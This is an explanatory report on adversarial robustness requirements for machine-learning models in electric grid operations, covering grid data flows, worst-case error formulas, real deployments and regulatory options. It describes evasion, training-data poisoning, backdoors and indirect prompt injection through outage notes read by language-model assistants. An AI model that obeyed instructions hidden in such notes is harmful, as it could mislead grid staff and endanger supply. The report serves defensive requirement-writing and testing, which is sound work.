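# Adversarial robustness requirements for machine learning in electric grid operations

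## How grids are operated and what adversarial robustness means

Adversarial robustness is how well a machine-learning model keeps working when someone deliberately alters its inputs or its training data. The field developed largely around spam filters and image recognition, where researchers found that small, carefully chosen changes could make an accurate model give a wrong answer. It matters for the grid because operators use learned models to forecast demand and renewable output, and have begun to bring them closer to live operations. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes decision-support systems that give real-time recommendations to control-room staff at ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid.

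Several kinds of organisation share responsibility for the US grid. Utilities own lines and substations and deliver power to customers. Regional grid operators, such as ERCOT, run the transmission network across many utilities' territories. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces reliability standards for the bulk power system, meaning the high-voltage network and the large generators that feed it. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves those standards and, according to its *Reliability Primer* (2024), oversees the reliable operation of that system. There are more than 80 mandatory standards, according to FERC's *Reliability Explainer*, including the cyber and physical security rules known as the CIP standards. FERC leaves local distribution networks to the states and their utility commissions.

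### From the substation to the control room

To measure the power flowing along a high-voltage line, instrument transformers at the substation scale the line's current and voltage down to levels that electronics can handle, and a meter converts them into a reading in megawatts. A remote terminal unit, a small computer on site, sends the reading to the control centre's SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system, which collects field measurements and sends commands back to equipment. All of these machines are operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. New readings arrive every few seconds, and some come from neighbouring utilities over links between control centres, so operators monitor the grid partly through instruments that someone else maintains.

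The reading then goes to the energy management system (EMS), the control-room software that estimates, analyses and helps run the transmission network. NERC's *Analysis and Risk Mitigations for Loss of EMS Functions (2018–2020)* (2021) defines its main applications. The state estimator combines the measurements with a model of the network to compute the voltage at every bus, a junction where lines and equipment meet. Because all meters are slightly wrong and some contradict each other, it finds the voltages and flows that best fit the whole set of measurements. Bad-data detection flags measurements that do not fit. Real-time contingency analysis starts from the estimate and simulates possible failures, so the operator can find out that losing one line would overload another while both are still in service.

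By this stage the original readings have mostly been combined into a computed estimate of the grid's state, and any error the estimator misses carries into the calculations that use it. One of these is dispatch, which decides how much each power plant should produce. In the regional markets, software repeats this calculation every few minutes to find the cheapest combination of plants that keeps the lines within their limits. Between runs, automatic generation control adjusts plants' output using the grid's frequency, the plants' actual output and the flows to neighbouring grids, without anyone approving each adjustment. The operator still decides whether to believe an alarm, reroute power, call on reserves or, in extreme cases, disconnect customers.

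Demand forecasts use weather predictions, past demand and the calendar, and much of that information never passes through a substation. Day-ahead forecasts help determine which plants start up, since some need many hours' notice, and shorter-term forecasts feed directly into dispatch. The state estimator cannot catch a bad forecast because it only compares measurements of the grid's current state, and the forecast is about future hours.

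A protective relay measures current and voltage at the substation and opens a circuit breaker when it detects a fault, typically in a fraction of a second and without waiting for the control room. This limits the damage that a false value in the EMS can do to equipment. It gives the wider system less protection, because when a relay correctly disconnects an overloaded line, that line's power shifts to neighbouring lines.

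Parts of this chain break fairly often for ordinary reasons. NERC counted 88 reported EMS failures in 2018, 74 in 2019 and 58 in 2020, with a median outage of about an hour. At least some of the decline reflects an April 2019 change to a reporting rule, after which companies seem to have stopped reporting many partial failures. Close to half of the failures involved losing state estimation or contingency analysis, yet none in the three years caused any loss of generation, transmission lines or customer load. That is good evidence that operators can cope when they lose a tool, but much weaker evidence that they can cope when a tool keeps running and shows them the wrong thing, because an operator who does not know that anything is wrong has no reason to switch to the backup.

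### Average error and worst-case error

A developer usually judges a forecaster by its average error on data that it has not seen before. Adversarial robustness concerns the worst error that somebody could cause. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the terminology that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes for this field, gloss accuracy as average-case performance and robustness as worst-case performance. A common way to write the second is

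$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\;\max_{x' \in A(x)} L\big(f(x'),\,y\big)\right]$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x$ is the true input and $y$ is the correct answer. For a demand forecaster, $x$ might be tomorrow's predicted temperatures and $y$ the demand that actually occurs. $A(x)$ is the set of inputs that the attacker could put in place of $x$, including $x$ itself. $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output $f(x')$ gets further from $y$. The maximum is the loss from the most damaging substitute in the set, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages that loss over the situations the model meets in use. A low $R(f)$ means a robust model. Averaging is questionable for a grid, since a forecaster could do well over the year and still fail on the hottest afternoon. A stricter version replaces the average with the loss in the worst hour under the worst alteration.

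Random errors and errors chosen by an attacker can have very different effects even when they are the same size, as an invented example shows. Suppose a forecaster averages the predicted temperatures for 25 weather stations and adds 300 megawatts of demand for every extra degree Celsius. If each station's figure is off by about one degree, independently and at random, the errors mostly cancel. The error in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of stations, to about a fifth of a degree, or 60 megawatts. An attacker who lowers all 25 figures by one degree lowers the forecast by 300 megawatts, because the errors all point the same way. If the attacker can reach only five stations, the shift is 60 megawatts, about the same as the random error.

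A robustness figure depends heavily on $A(x)$ and means little without it. $A(x)$ is the mathematical form of part of the threat model, the stated assumptions about what an attacker knows, can alter and wants. Image researchers often restrict the attacker to changes that a person would not see. *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) argues that grids need a different restriction, because physical laws tie the measurements together and existing detectors already check for readings that break those laws. For example, the power entering a substation must equal the power leaving it plus losses. This probably rules out many small changes that would be possible in an image, but it may allow some large ones if every related reading changes to match.

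The attacker's knowledge is the other part of the threat model that strongly affects results. In a white-box test, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its training data. In a black-box test, the attacker knows little or nothing and can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. Gray-box tests fall in between. Vassilev and colleagues call the white-box assumptions very strong but defend them as a way to test against the worst case. A white-box failure therefore shows that a weakness exists, but not how likely anyone is to find it.

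Noise, sensor failure and drift can all produce wrong outputs without an attacker. Noise is the small random error in any instrument. A failed sensor sends nothing, gets stuck on one value, or reports nonsense. Drift happens when conditions no longer match the training data, for instance when a district fills up with rooftop solar panels and its midday demand changes. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, lists manipulation of data and models, poor data quality, and model drift as separate entries in its table of risks. Vassilev and colleagues likewise leave ordinary inaccuracy out of their subject.

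In a control room, a stuck sensor and a falsified one may look identical on the screen, and the sensible first response to either may be to distrust the reading and use something else. The distinction between accidental faults and attacks matters more in testing. Years of good performance despite noise and broken sensors are evidence that a system tolerates accidental errors, but not that it would withstand an attacker who searches for the most harmful combination of errors.

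NERC uses "robustness" differently, to mean the power system's ability to absorb a disturbance, such as the sudden loss of a large plant, and keep operating. A grid can be robust in that sense while using a forecasting model that an attacker can easily manipulate, and the spare capacity that makes the grid robust may also protect it from the model's errors.

### Kinds of attack

Evasion means altering the inputs of a model already in use so that it gives a wrong output. The formula above describes evasion, and the attacker who shifts the temperature figures is an example of it. Evasion overlaps with false data injection, an older term in power engineering for falsifying measurements so that operators or software get a wrong picture of the grid. False data injection need not target a learned model, and much of the research on it concerns the conventional state estimator.

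Poisoning corrupts the data that a model is trained on. Zhang and colleagues write it as one optimisation problem inside another:

$$\max_{D_p}\; \mathcal{L}(D_t, \theta^*) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* \in \arg\min_{\theta}\; h_\theta(D_{tr} \cup D_p)$$

The inner problem is normal training. The utility looks for the model settings $\theta$ that minimise the training loss $h_\theta$ on its genuine records $D_{tr}$, without knowing that the attacker's records $D_p$ are mixed in. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses $D_p$ to maximise the trained model's loss $\mathcal{L}$ on later data $D_t$. The formula puts no limit on $D_p$, so a requirement based on it would have to add one, perhaps a maximum share of the records. Poisoning can also be selective. In a backdoor attack, the model behaves normally until a particular pattern appears in its input, so an ordinary accuracy test may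 not detect the attack.

In model inference, an attacker studies a model's outputs to work out how it is built or whether particular records were in its training data. The latter is a privacy concern if the records are household meter readings. Model inference doesn't directly disrupt the grid, but an attacker who learns a model's structure can use that knowledge to plan other attacks, so a utility that relied on secrecy loses some of its protection.

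Prompt injection affects large language models, which take instructions and information in the same stream of text. Vassilev and colleagues define it as exploiting the mixture of untrusted input with a prompt from a more trusted party, such as the application's designer. In the indirect form, the attacker plants instructions in material the model will read later, such as a maintenance report that an assistant summarises for a grid engineer. According to CISA, language models are typically found in utilities' business networks, while predictive models are more typical of the operational layers. Prompt injection is hard to fit into the formula because text has no natural equivalent of "within one degree". Limits on which documents the model may read, and on what it may do afterwards, are easier to write down and check than a limit on how much the words may change.

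### What a testable requirement contains

A contract could say that a forecasting system "shall be robust against adversarial attack". Nobody could fail that, or pass it. A version that somebody could test, for the invented forecaster with 25 weather stations, might run as follows:

> The day-ahead forecast shall fall by no more than 200 megawatts in any hour of the test year if any five of the 25 temperature inputs are wrong by up to 3 °C each. The vendor shall search for the worst case with full knowledge of the model, give the utility the results, and repeat the search after each retraining.

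The clause specifies which inputs an attacker may alter and by how much, which outcome the tester measures, what counts as a pass, and what evidence and retesting the vendor must provide.

Whether the model passes depends mostly on how many inputs the attacker can change. Changing five of the 25 station readings by 3 °C each moves the average by 0.6 °C and the forecast by 180 megawatts, so the model passes. Changing all 25 by the same amount moves the forecast by 900 megawatts, and the same model clearly fails. The right limit depends on facts about the utility rather than the model, such as how it receives its weather data. If all 25 readings come from one supplier through one connection, the clause should assume that they can all be wrong together, not just "any five". The clause also assumes that past demand and the training records are unaltered, so it covers evasion through the weather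 inputs but not poisoning.

The outcome measured in the clause is a fall in the forecast, because a forecast that is too low can leave the grid short of power, while one that is too high mostly wastes money. An average percentage error would not distinguish the two. One could also measure whether the false forecast changes which plants start, or whether customers lose supply. Those outcomes are closer to what people care about but harder to test, because they also depend on the rest of the grid and on what the operators notice.

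Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend a level of acceptable risk because it depends too much on the application. For a load forecaster, a natural basis for the pass mark is the reserve generation that the operator already holds against forecast errors. Ordinary errors use up some of that reserve, so 200 megawatts would make sense if roughly that much remains on a bad day. The pass mark also needs an accuracy condition, because a forecaster that ignores temperature altogether would pass the clause perfectly and be useless in a heat wave. Vassilev and colleagues say that testers should measure robustness and accuracy together, because improving one often reduces the other.

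The maximum in the formula makes robustness hard to verify. Anyone can work out the worst case by hand for a simple average of temperatures, but most learned models are too complicated for that, so testers search for damaging inputs. A search can only show that the worst case is at least as bad as the worst one it found, so failing to find a successful attack is weak evidence of robustness unless the search was strong. A mathematical certificate guarantees that the error cannot exceed some bound, but such proofs take a lot of computation and do not exist for every model. Vassilev and colleagues say that researchers have repeatedly published defences after testing them against weak attacks, and that stronger attacks then broke them. They want testers to design attacks for the particular defence. They also complain that published results are routinely impossible to compare because each paper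 makes its own assumptions.

Retraining is also a problem, because each round produces a new model that earlier tests did not cover. Under the clause above, a utility that retrains its forecaster every week would have to run 52 searches a year. A workable version would need to define which changes are too small to require a new search.

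## Where machine learning is used in grid operations

Grid operators have long used machine learning mostly for forecasting. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applications in Modern Power Systems* identifies short-term demand forecasting with neural networks as one of the industry's earliest uses of machine learning. Learned models for state estimation, protection and switching, which are closer to the equipment, are mostly still being researched or planned. Operators are also running a growing number of pilots, several of which use language models.

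Nobody has a full count of these uses. Utility Dive's *Trendline on AI in the Power Sector* reported in September 2026 that New York's Public Service Commission had ordered the state's utilities to file a complete inventory, noting that the "actual extent and scope" of AI in their operations was unclear. The commission defines AI as any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet goals that people set, which includes old regression forecasters as well as chatbots. A narrower definition could easily have left out some of the models that most affect dispatch.

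### How far along the uses are

For a white paper on AI in real-time operations, NERC asked 47 survey respondents to score possible uses from 0 (will not use) to 5 (in production). Load prediction averaged 2.83, state estimation 1.48, and switching orders (step-by-step instructions for opening and closing equipment) 1.08.

An average on this scale doesn't show how the answers were distributed. A mean of 2.83 could come from a group in which nearly everyone was testing a load forecaster, or from one in which about 27 organisations had it in production and the other 20 had ruled it out. The low averages are easier to interpret because they limit how many respondents could have answered 5 (in production). Even if all 47 answered every question, at most 13 could have had machine learning in production for state estimation, and at most ten for switching orders. The real numbers are probably much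 lower, because answers of 1 or 2 also count towards the total.

The survey's sample is small for an industry with hundreds of utilities, and organisations interested in AI may have been more likely to respond. The survey also predates the deployments of 2025 and 2026. It is therefore better evidence of the order in which uses rank than of how common each one is now. The newer deployments mostly fit the same order. Language models are the exception, because the survey's figures for load prediction, state estimation and switching do not indicate how many operators would soon be trying them out.

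European work suggests similar caution about control-room tools. *A Pioneering Roadmap for ML-Driven Algorithmic Advancements in Electrical Networks* (Marot, 2024), written with the participation of the French transmission operator RTE, draws on a survey of 110 experts about where machine learning could improve operators' software. It concludes that operators need to change how they do research and development to progress faster without lowering their testing and safety standards. *Electric utilities can use AI to improve service*, from Stanford's Bits & Watts Initiative, presents a report developed with partners including Terna, Italy's transmission operator, and the European industry association Eurelectric. Participants said that adoption would depend on trusted data, validation and regulators' confidence, among other things. Both works provide better evidence of the obstacles to adoption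 than of what European control rooms use today.

### Load forecasting

In a presentation on AI, Texas RE (2026), which monitors compliance with NERC's standards in Texas, described how forecasts are usually made. A fairly simple model, such as a linear regression or a random forest (the average of many decision trees), produces the forecast from past demand and weather data. An operator then reviews the forecast before anyone makes a decision. This review is realistic for a forecast for the next day but less so for one that arrives every five minutes.

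According to the NERC white paper, MISO, which runs the transmission grid across much of the central United States, forecasts demand at five-minute intervals with linear regression and over seven days with neural networks. A tester can calculate the worst case for a linear regression exactly, because the model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. With a neural network, the tester generally has to search for the worst case.

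People also have less time to notice a mistake in the five-minute forecast than in the seven-day one. Dispatch can act on the five-minute forecast within minutes. Planners use the seven-day forecast to decide, for example, which lines can go out of service for maintenance. They have hours or days to question a strange number, and a newer forecast will usually replace the old one before the day arrives.

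PJM, which operates the grid in all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia, has had more difficulty getting new models into use. Walter, Cabezas and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence*, say that the company was still analysing machine learning for load forecasting, and they cite its studies of five-minute and hourly forecasts. They also describe a project in which volunteers tried to predict net interchange, the power that PJM exchanges with neighbouring grids. The volunteers used XGBoost, a method that builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it. The model did exceptionally well on some connections, and the team planned to put it into production, but PJM ended the project because it had no dedicated staff to evaluate and maintain the model. Without such staff, a company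 would also struggle to repeat a robustness test after each retraining.

Forecasting models need maintenance because demand patterns change. Walter and colleagues report that PJM's weekday peak load fell by an average of 10.4% between March and May 2020, when pandemic restrictions kept people at home. A model trained on earlier years would have forecast load as if offices and factories were open. Walter and colleagues say that gradual declines in a model's performance are harder to deal with, since staff may not know when to retrain the model or switch to a backup.

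ERCOT has more recently added two forecasts. One predicts how much energy the batteries on its grid will hold, and the other predicts the demand of cryptocurrency miners, who tend to use less power when prices are high. In *System Operations Update*, a briefing for ERCOT's board, Woodfin (2026) reports that staff have used both for "general operational awareness" since June 2025 and are still tuning them. The battery model's inputs include the current wind, solar and demand forecasts and the batteries' expected use and past behaviour. The mining forecast supplements ERCOT's main demand forecast, which does not explicitly model how miners respond to prices.

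According to ERCOT's 2025 review, both tools update hourly. They forecast two hours ahead in five-minute steps, and a day and a week ahead in hourly steps. Seven kinds of model, most of them built from decision trees, each produce a forecast, and the software averages the results. A separate neural network provides an additional forecast for some extreme weather. Averaging helps when the models make different mistakes, but much less when they all receive the same false input. A wrong wind forecast would probably push most of the seven in the same direction.

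The review calls both tools machine learning, but Woodfin says the mining forecast uses a statistical model. Machine learning and statistics overlap, and textbooks on both cover linear regression. A rule that applied only to "machine learning" would give companies a reason to argue about the label, while New York's broader definition would cover the mining forecast either way.

Santee Cooper, South Carolina's state-owned power company, plans to use Google's WeatherNext 2, a machine-learning weather model that forecasts up to 15 days ahead, to replace the traditional forecasts it uses to predict load. According to Utility Dive, its chief financial officer said that a one-degree difference in the forecast changes demand by about 100 megawatts. Running short of power on a very hot or cold day could cost up to $100,000 an hour in emergency power. A utility can use figures like these to express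 a limit on temperature errors in megawatts and dollars.

When a load forecaster takes its inputs from a learned weather model, a tester also has to consider the weather model, which belongs to another company and which the utility may not be able to inspect. Testing the load forecaster with altered temperatures would still show how it responds to bad weather data, but not how easily someone could make the weather model produce those temperatures.

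### Wind and solar forecasting

Wind and solar forecasts usually estimate how many megawatts a plant will produce from weather predictions and the plant's location, equipment and recent output. Forecasts for the next few minutes or hours rely heavily on recent output, while those for the next day rely mostly on predicted wind speed and cloud cover. Linear regression, random forests and neural networks are all common, and ERCOT lists each as suitable for the task. Dispatch software uses the near-term forecasts, and staff use the longer-term ones to decide how much reserve generation they need.

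Operators often combine the forecasts into net load, which is demand minus wind and solar output, or the amount of power that other sources must supply. ERCOT aims to keep the mean absolute error of its day-ahead net-load forecast at or below 4,000 megawatts, and Woodfin says it has been meeting that goal. That limit is about 6% of ERCOT's record November demand of 64,698 megawatts, set in 2025.

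An average forecast error can hide large misses on a few evenings when the sun goes down and the wind drops. ERCOT has considered using machine learning to identify the weather patterns that make such misses more likely and to warn its operators. These warnings would help with difficult weather but not necessarily with false data, since an attacker could choose values that resemble a day that is easy to forecast.

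### State estimation, fault detection and protection

A learned state estimator would take in roughly the same measurements as a conventional one and, like it, return the voltages across the network. Researchers typically train a neural network for this on past or simulated states of the grid. One attraction is speed, because a trained network produces an answer in a single pass, while the conventional estimator usually has to solve its equations in repeated steps. SCADA readings arrive every few seconds, but a faster estimator could make better use of phasor measurement units, which record voltage and current with precise timestamps and report several times a second or more.

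Operators would rarely look at each voltage the model produced, because contingency analysis and other software would use the estimate immediately. The survey's average of 1.48 suggests that few companies were close to relying on such a system. A learned model could also have a smaller role. ERCOT says it has to limit the scope of some real-time studies because security-constrained optimal power flow takes so long to compute. This calculation searches for the best way to run the grid within its limits, including those that would apply after a failure. ERCOT thinks machine learning might speed it up. If the model only suggested which cases to study first, and the existing software still solved them, a bad suggestion could cause the software to miss a case but not to produce a false solution.

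In fault detection, the inputs are usually currents and voltages, and the output is a category, such as "fault" or "no fault". Texas RE lists logistic regression, which estimates the probability of each category, among the common algorithms for this kind of work. The time available to act on a model's output depends on how it is used. A repair crew can spend an hour studying a model's diagnosis of a damaged transformer, but a protective relay must act within a fraction of a second, which is too little time for a person to approve the result.

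*Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Power System Protection*, a report by IEEE PES PSRC, an engineering committee that specialises in relays, lists the detection of high-impedance faults with neural networks as an emerging application. Such a fault can happen when a broken line falls on dry ground or touches a tree. It may start a fire, but it draws so little current that ordinary relays often fail to distinguish it from normal demand, which is a strong reason to try machine learning. The report also lists the use of phasor measurements to give early warning of long-term voltage instability as an emerging application. This instability develops over minutes, so a model could alert an operator instead of opening a breaker by itself.

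### Anomaly detection

Anomaly detectors look for data that differ from the usual pattern. ERCOT's review describes one that staff were developing in 2025 to find errors in the real-time market. It compares prices with the inputs to the dispatch software and uses statistical tests, decision trees and neural networks. The staff who validate market results act on its output after the event.

ERCOT built the tool because most pricing anomalies came from erroneous inputs to dispatch, and the fixed rules it used to look for them could miss some problems for more than six months. Nothing suggests that these errors were deliberate, but they show that wrong data can get into a live dispatch system and stay there for a long time. An attacker who falsified an input would benefit from the same weakness. ERCOT also lists as a possible future use a model that learns what the readings from each source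 normally look like and flags those that don't fit, which would be closer to a security tool.

PJM tried anomaly detection on demand at individual points of the network. The team could watch the anomalies move across the map as a storm passed, which suggests that the method was detecting real events, but PJM dropped the project because no one could tell from the results what to do. Walter and colleagues describe a similar problem with a tool for spotting unusual bids in a financial market that PJM runs. A flag showed only that a bid was different, PJM had no set procedure for following it up, and changes in the market data kept breaking the displays. A requirement to install an anomaly detector could fail for the same reason unless it also specifies who must respond to an alert and how.

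### Outage management

Much of outage management is handling requests from utilities and power plants to take equipment out of service for planned work. The grid operator checks whether the rest of the system can cope. CAISO, which runs most of California's grid, handles hundreds of outages a day. In 2025 it was piloting Genie, a set of language-model programs from the software company OATI. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* describes one program that scans the requests and their free-text notes for important terms and flags possible discrepancies, another that finds similar past outages, and others that write nightly summaries. Genie can also point staff to the operating procedures that seem most relevant to a request.

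CAISO's staff still decide on the requests. As of July 2025 they were testing four of the programs separately, aiming to add them to the main outage software by December. Their first measure of success was the time Genie saved, which is a poor measure of mistakes. An engineer who reads three recommended documents instead of searching through hundreds will finish sooner but may miss a fourth that mattered. Genie also reads notes written by other companies, in which an attacker could hide instructions for a language model. OATI runs the models in its own data centres, where CAISO's data are already stored, which reduces the risk of a leak but doesn't protect against instructions hidden in the notes.

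PJM tested an older kind of text analysis on a narrower problem. Its staff read outage tickets to work out whether a company is about to switch on new equipment, which is slow and sometimes leads to errors. XGBoost gave the best balance between false alarms and missed cases. But companies write their tickets differently, so PJM would have needed to prepare each company's text separately. It decided that the task was too important and the process too complicated to automate, and left the work to its staff.

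Another PJM experiment came much closer to controlling the grid. During a severe windstorm in 2022, PJM told the utility American Electric Power to disconnect some customers as a precaution against cascading failures. Sixteen transmission lines or other elements were out of service, and PJM's tools mainly suited situations with a single possible failure and a single overloaded line. PJM researchers later developed a method that calculates how much demand to cut when several limits apply at once. A clustering algorithm, which groups similar items, then suggests alternative sets of local power lines to disconnect. Walter and colleagues report that the tests succeeded but that an operator would still have to verify each plan before PJM sent it to a utility. In such an emergency the operator might have only minutes, and the interacting limits that make a plan hard to produce also make it hard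 to check.

Utilities also predict unplanned outages, for example to decide where repair crews should wait before a storm. New York's regulators say utilities there already use AI for outage prediction. A wrong outage forecast can delay repairs, but it doesn't normally change how power flows.

### Language-model assistants

Most of the assistants that operators have publicly described are used to search or summarise documents. PJM gave a group of employees a chatbot that answered questions about its public manuals, tariff and operating agreement. After several months, PJM judged the tool imperfect but potentially a significant help to productivity. The chatbot did not need live grid data, and employees could check its answers against the documents. By October 2026, PJM had also deployed HyperQ, a tool developed with Google's Tapestry project that reviews applications to connect new power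 plants. According to Khan (2026), in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, it checks, for instance, whether developers have shown that they control their proposed sites. This is planning work, and a mistake might delay a project or let a weak application through without affecting the grid that day.

Assistants for the control room are less mature. NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a presentation from a US national laboratory for energy research, covers eGridGPT, a language-model assistant meant to advise operators. ERCOT's review suggests that language models could monitor SCADA and phasor data and recommend emergency actions, including cutting off customers, but it also warns that the models' probabilistic nature limits their reliability in critical applications. The suggested use is hard to reconcile with this warning unless an operator has the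 time and information to check the advice.

Governments and companies are nevertheless investing in such tools. Larson (2026) reported in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US Department of Energy is funding AI to help manage grid operations and support operators in real time. Khan, PJM's chief strategy officer, says the company is "not talking about autonomous operation of the grid" and that the operator's discretion matters more than ever. Santee Cooper has said it will use AI agents to carry out multi-step processes autonomously. It declined to say which ones, and they may well be office tasks.

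Poor records may hold these plans back more than doubts about the models' abilities. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) quotes an expert who believes that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. Such a utility would struggle to investigate a bad recommendation, and might never learn whether it came from an ordinary error or someone's interference.

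### How much the models do on their own

The uses differ in how much a person is involved before a model's output changes the grid. Some models only provide information, and a person decides what to do with it. Others recommend a particular action or conclusion. Some systems prepare an action and wait for a person to approve it before carrying it out, while others act without human review.

Short-term load forecasting ranks higher on this scale than its reputation as routine software suggests, because dispatch software turns its forecasts into instructions for power plants. At some grid operators a person approves each dispatch result, and staff can usually correct a forecast by hand. But a new result arrives every few minutes, so they can't check every forecast from scratch, and the table therefore counts such a forecast as acting alone. A chatbot that explains the manuals is a newer and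 far more complicated model, but it has much less direct influence on the grid.

| Level of autonomy | What happens to the output | In use | In pilots, development or research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informs | A person reads it and decides whether to do anything | Seven-day load forecasts (MISO); battery and crypto-mining forecasts (ERCOT) | Price-anomaly detection (ERCOT); chatbot for manuals (PJM) |
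| Recommends | A person considers a proposed action or conclusion | Review of connection requests (PJM), which is planning work | Genie for outage requests (CAISO); eGridGPT (NLR) |
| Acts after approval | The software prepares an action and a person must approve it | None of the examples above | Plans for disconnecting customers (PJM, tested only); switching orders (1.08 in the NERC survey) |
| Acts alone | It takes effect without anyone reviewing that particular output | Five-minute load forecasts that feed dispatch (MISO) | Learned state estimators that feed other software; neural networks in protective relays |

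## Four views of what should be required

The more a model does on its own, the more a utility needs assurance that an attacker cannot manipulate it. There are four broad views of what to require: secure the computers and data around the model, test the model itself against attacks, limit what it can decide, or keep requirements light enough that they don't delay useful tools. Most of the organisations involved hold more than one of these views, and documents from NERC and CISA contain support for several.

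### Secure the systems around the model

An attacker has to reach a model's data before altering them. In the earlier formula, if nobody can tamper with any of the inputs, the set $A(x)$ contains only the true input $x$, and the worst-case error equals the ordinary error. The measures that keep attackers away from the model also protect everything else on the network. This matters because an attacker who has taken over the control room's software may be able to open circuit breakers directly, which would be a simpler way to cause a blackout than misleading a load forecaster.

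NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (2026), which assesses whether the CIP standards still give the grid enough baseline protection, makes the fullest official case for putting basic security first. It gives priority to multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) for remote access, calling it "one of the most impactful and immediately actionable safeguards". It also calls for basic practices such as keeping track of what equipment utilities have, how it is configured and which software needs patching. Its other priority is to protect the SCADA and generation-control data that travel over telephone companies' lines. The protocols that carry these data often lack built-in encryption or a way to detect altered messages, and the current CIP standard on protecting such links covers only those between control centres. Many grid models would take in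 measurements sent over the unprotected links.

Another argument is that utilities should establish good basic practice before adding adversarial testing. Georgoulis, in *CIP Roadmap*, a summary for Texas RE, says that good basic practice makes other controls more effective, including internal network monitoring. NERC explains that a monitoring tool produces many ambiguous alerts if the utility doesn't know what equipment and traffic to expect. Similarly, a utility can't write a sensible threat model for adversarial testing of a machine learning model without knowing where the model's data comes from.

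NERC does not say that these measures would protect a learned model, though. When it matched risks with controls, the only control it listed against attacks on AI tools was a set of incident-response playbooks, which tell staff what to do after an attack. CISA comes closer, saying that "access control, auditing, and encryption still apply" to AI systems, but it adds that these systems also face their own risks, such as prompt injection. Neither organization claims in these documents that a secure network is enough to make the model secure.

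### Test the model itself

Encryption protects a message between the sender and the receiver. If a sensor reports a false value, or someone changes the value before the sender encrypts it, the control centre still receives a false value. In the example of the forecaster with 25 weather stations, the utility could secure every computer it owns and still receive false temperatures from its weather supplier.

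In *Safety Assurance of AI-Enabled Power Cyber-Physical Systems*, a review of research on AI in grids, Xie calls for separate assurance of "the integrity and dependability of decision-making itself". Cybersecurity keeps unauthorised people away from data and equipment, and conventional control engineering keeps the physical system stable, but neither establishes that a learned model will make sound decisions when its inputs are unusual or false.

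Xie's main complaint is that researchers mostly judge models by accuracy or similar scores, without working out how the errors would affect voltage, frequency or reserves. The remedies include stress tests on difficult scenarios and closed-loop validation, in which the model's decisions change a simulated grid and the simulator feeds the resulting measurements back to the model. A voltage controller can look accurate on recorded data and still destabilise a grid, because recorded data don't change in response to its actions.

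Other researchers also treat attacks on grid models as a distinct problem. Zhang and colleagues reviewed attacks and countermeasures. *A Scoping Review of Machine Learning Applications in Power System Protection* (2025) says that research on learned protection systems should "prioritize adversarial robustness". It adds that these systems must handle noisy or atypical inputs that "unintentionally resemble adversarial examples". Testing is therefore worthwhile even if no attacker ever appears, because a search for damaging inputs may uncover mistakes that an unusual fault or a bad sensor would eventually have triggered.

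However, the scoping review addresses its recommendation to researchers. Turning that research priority into a regulatory requirement would take a repeatable test and a pass mark. CISA's voluntary advice is closer to operating practice. It recommends that operators include adversarial inputs and data poisoning in their threat models and use red teams, which play the attacker, to look for weaknesses.

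### Limit what the model can decide

Tests cover only the attacks that testers think of, but a limit on the model's authority can also contain unforeseen attacks, drift, software bugs and broken sensors. Suppose the utility in the example lets the new forecaster differ from a simpler backup by up to 200 megawatts and requires an operator to approve anything beyond that. If the backup is sound, false data can then move the forecast used in dispatch at most 200 megawatts from the backup without an operator's approval, no matter how the attacker produced the error.

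CISA states the principle behind this approach: "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety" (the physical safety of people and equipment). It advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and to set thresholds for returning to a system without AI. It says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. NERC's 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations likewise leaves operators with the final say and calls for a ready fallback, a simpler automatic or manual method that takes over when a model fails or someone distrusts it. Xie also says that a model's authority should pass to verified rule-based controllers or human-supervised operation when monitoring detects unsafe behaviour.

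Operators already run the grid so that it would survive the loss of any one line or generator, however reliable that equipment has been. Assuming that any model might fail is a natural extension of this practice.

Limiting what a model can do without approval gives up some of its benefit. A better forecaster is useful precisely when it disagrees with the simple one, and every disagreement that needs approval takes up an operator's time. A learned protective relay acts too fast for approval, so any limit on it would have to be automatic, such as a conventional relay that works alongside it.

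### Keep requirements from delaying useful tools

A grid without a new tool is not necessarily safer than a grid with an imperfect one. ERCOT says that decision-support systems let operators make "more informed and faster decisions during critical moments". In *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence by Electric Utilities*, Slate, Parisot and colleagues (2024) see "vast, yet largely untapped potential" for AI to speed up the move to clean energy, but they count trustworthiness and cybersecurity among the problems to weigh against its benefits. If they are right about the benefits, delay means going without them for longer. While a utility tests the new tool, it also keeps using the old method, which may never have been tested against an attacker. A rule that covered only new models could keep a fragile old one in service for longer.

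Whether an adversarial test is worth the delay depends on how much it lowers the chance of a successful attack, as a rough calculation shows. Santee Cooper put the cost of emergency power at up to $100,000 an hour. Suppose a better forecaster would save a utility ten such hours a year, or $1 million. A test that delays the forecaster by six months then costs the utility about $500,000, plus the cost of the test itself. If a successful attack would cost $50 million, the test has to lower the chance of one by at least a percentage point over the model's life to make up for the delay. That seems plausible for a model that feeds dispatch automatically and implausible for a chatbot that searches manuals, though nobody has a reliable figure for the chance of an attack.

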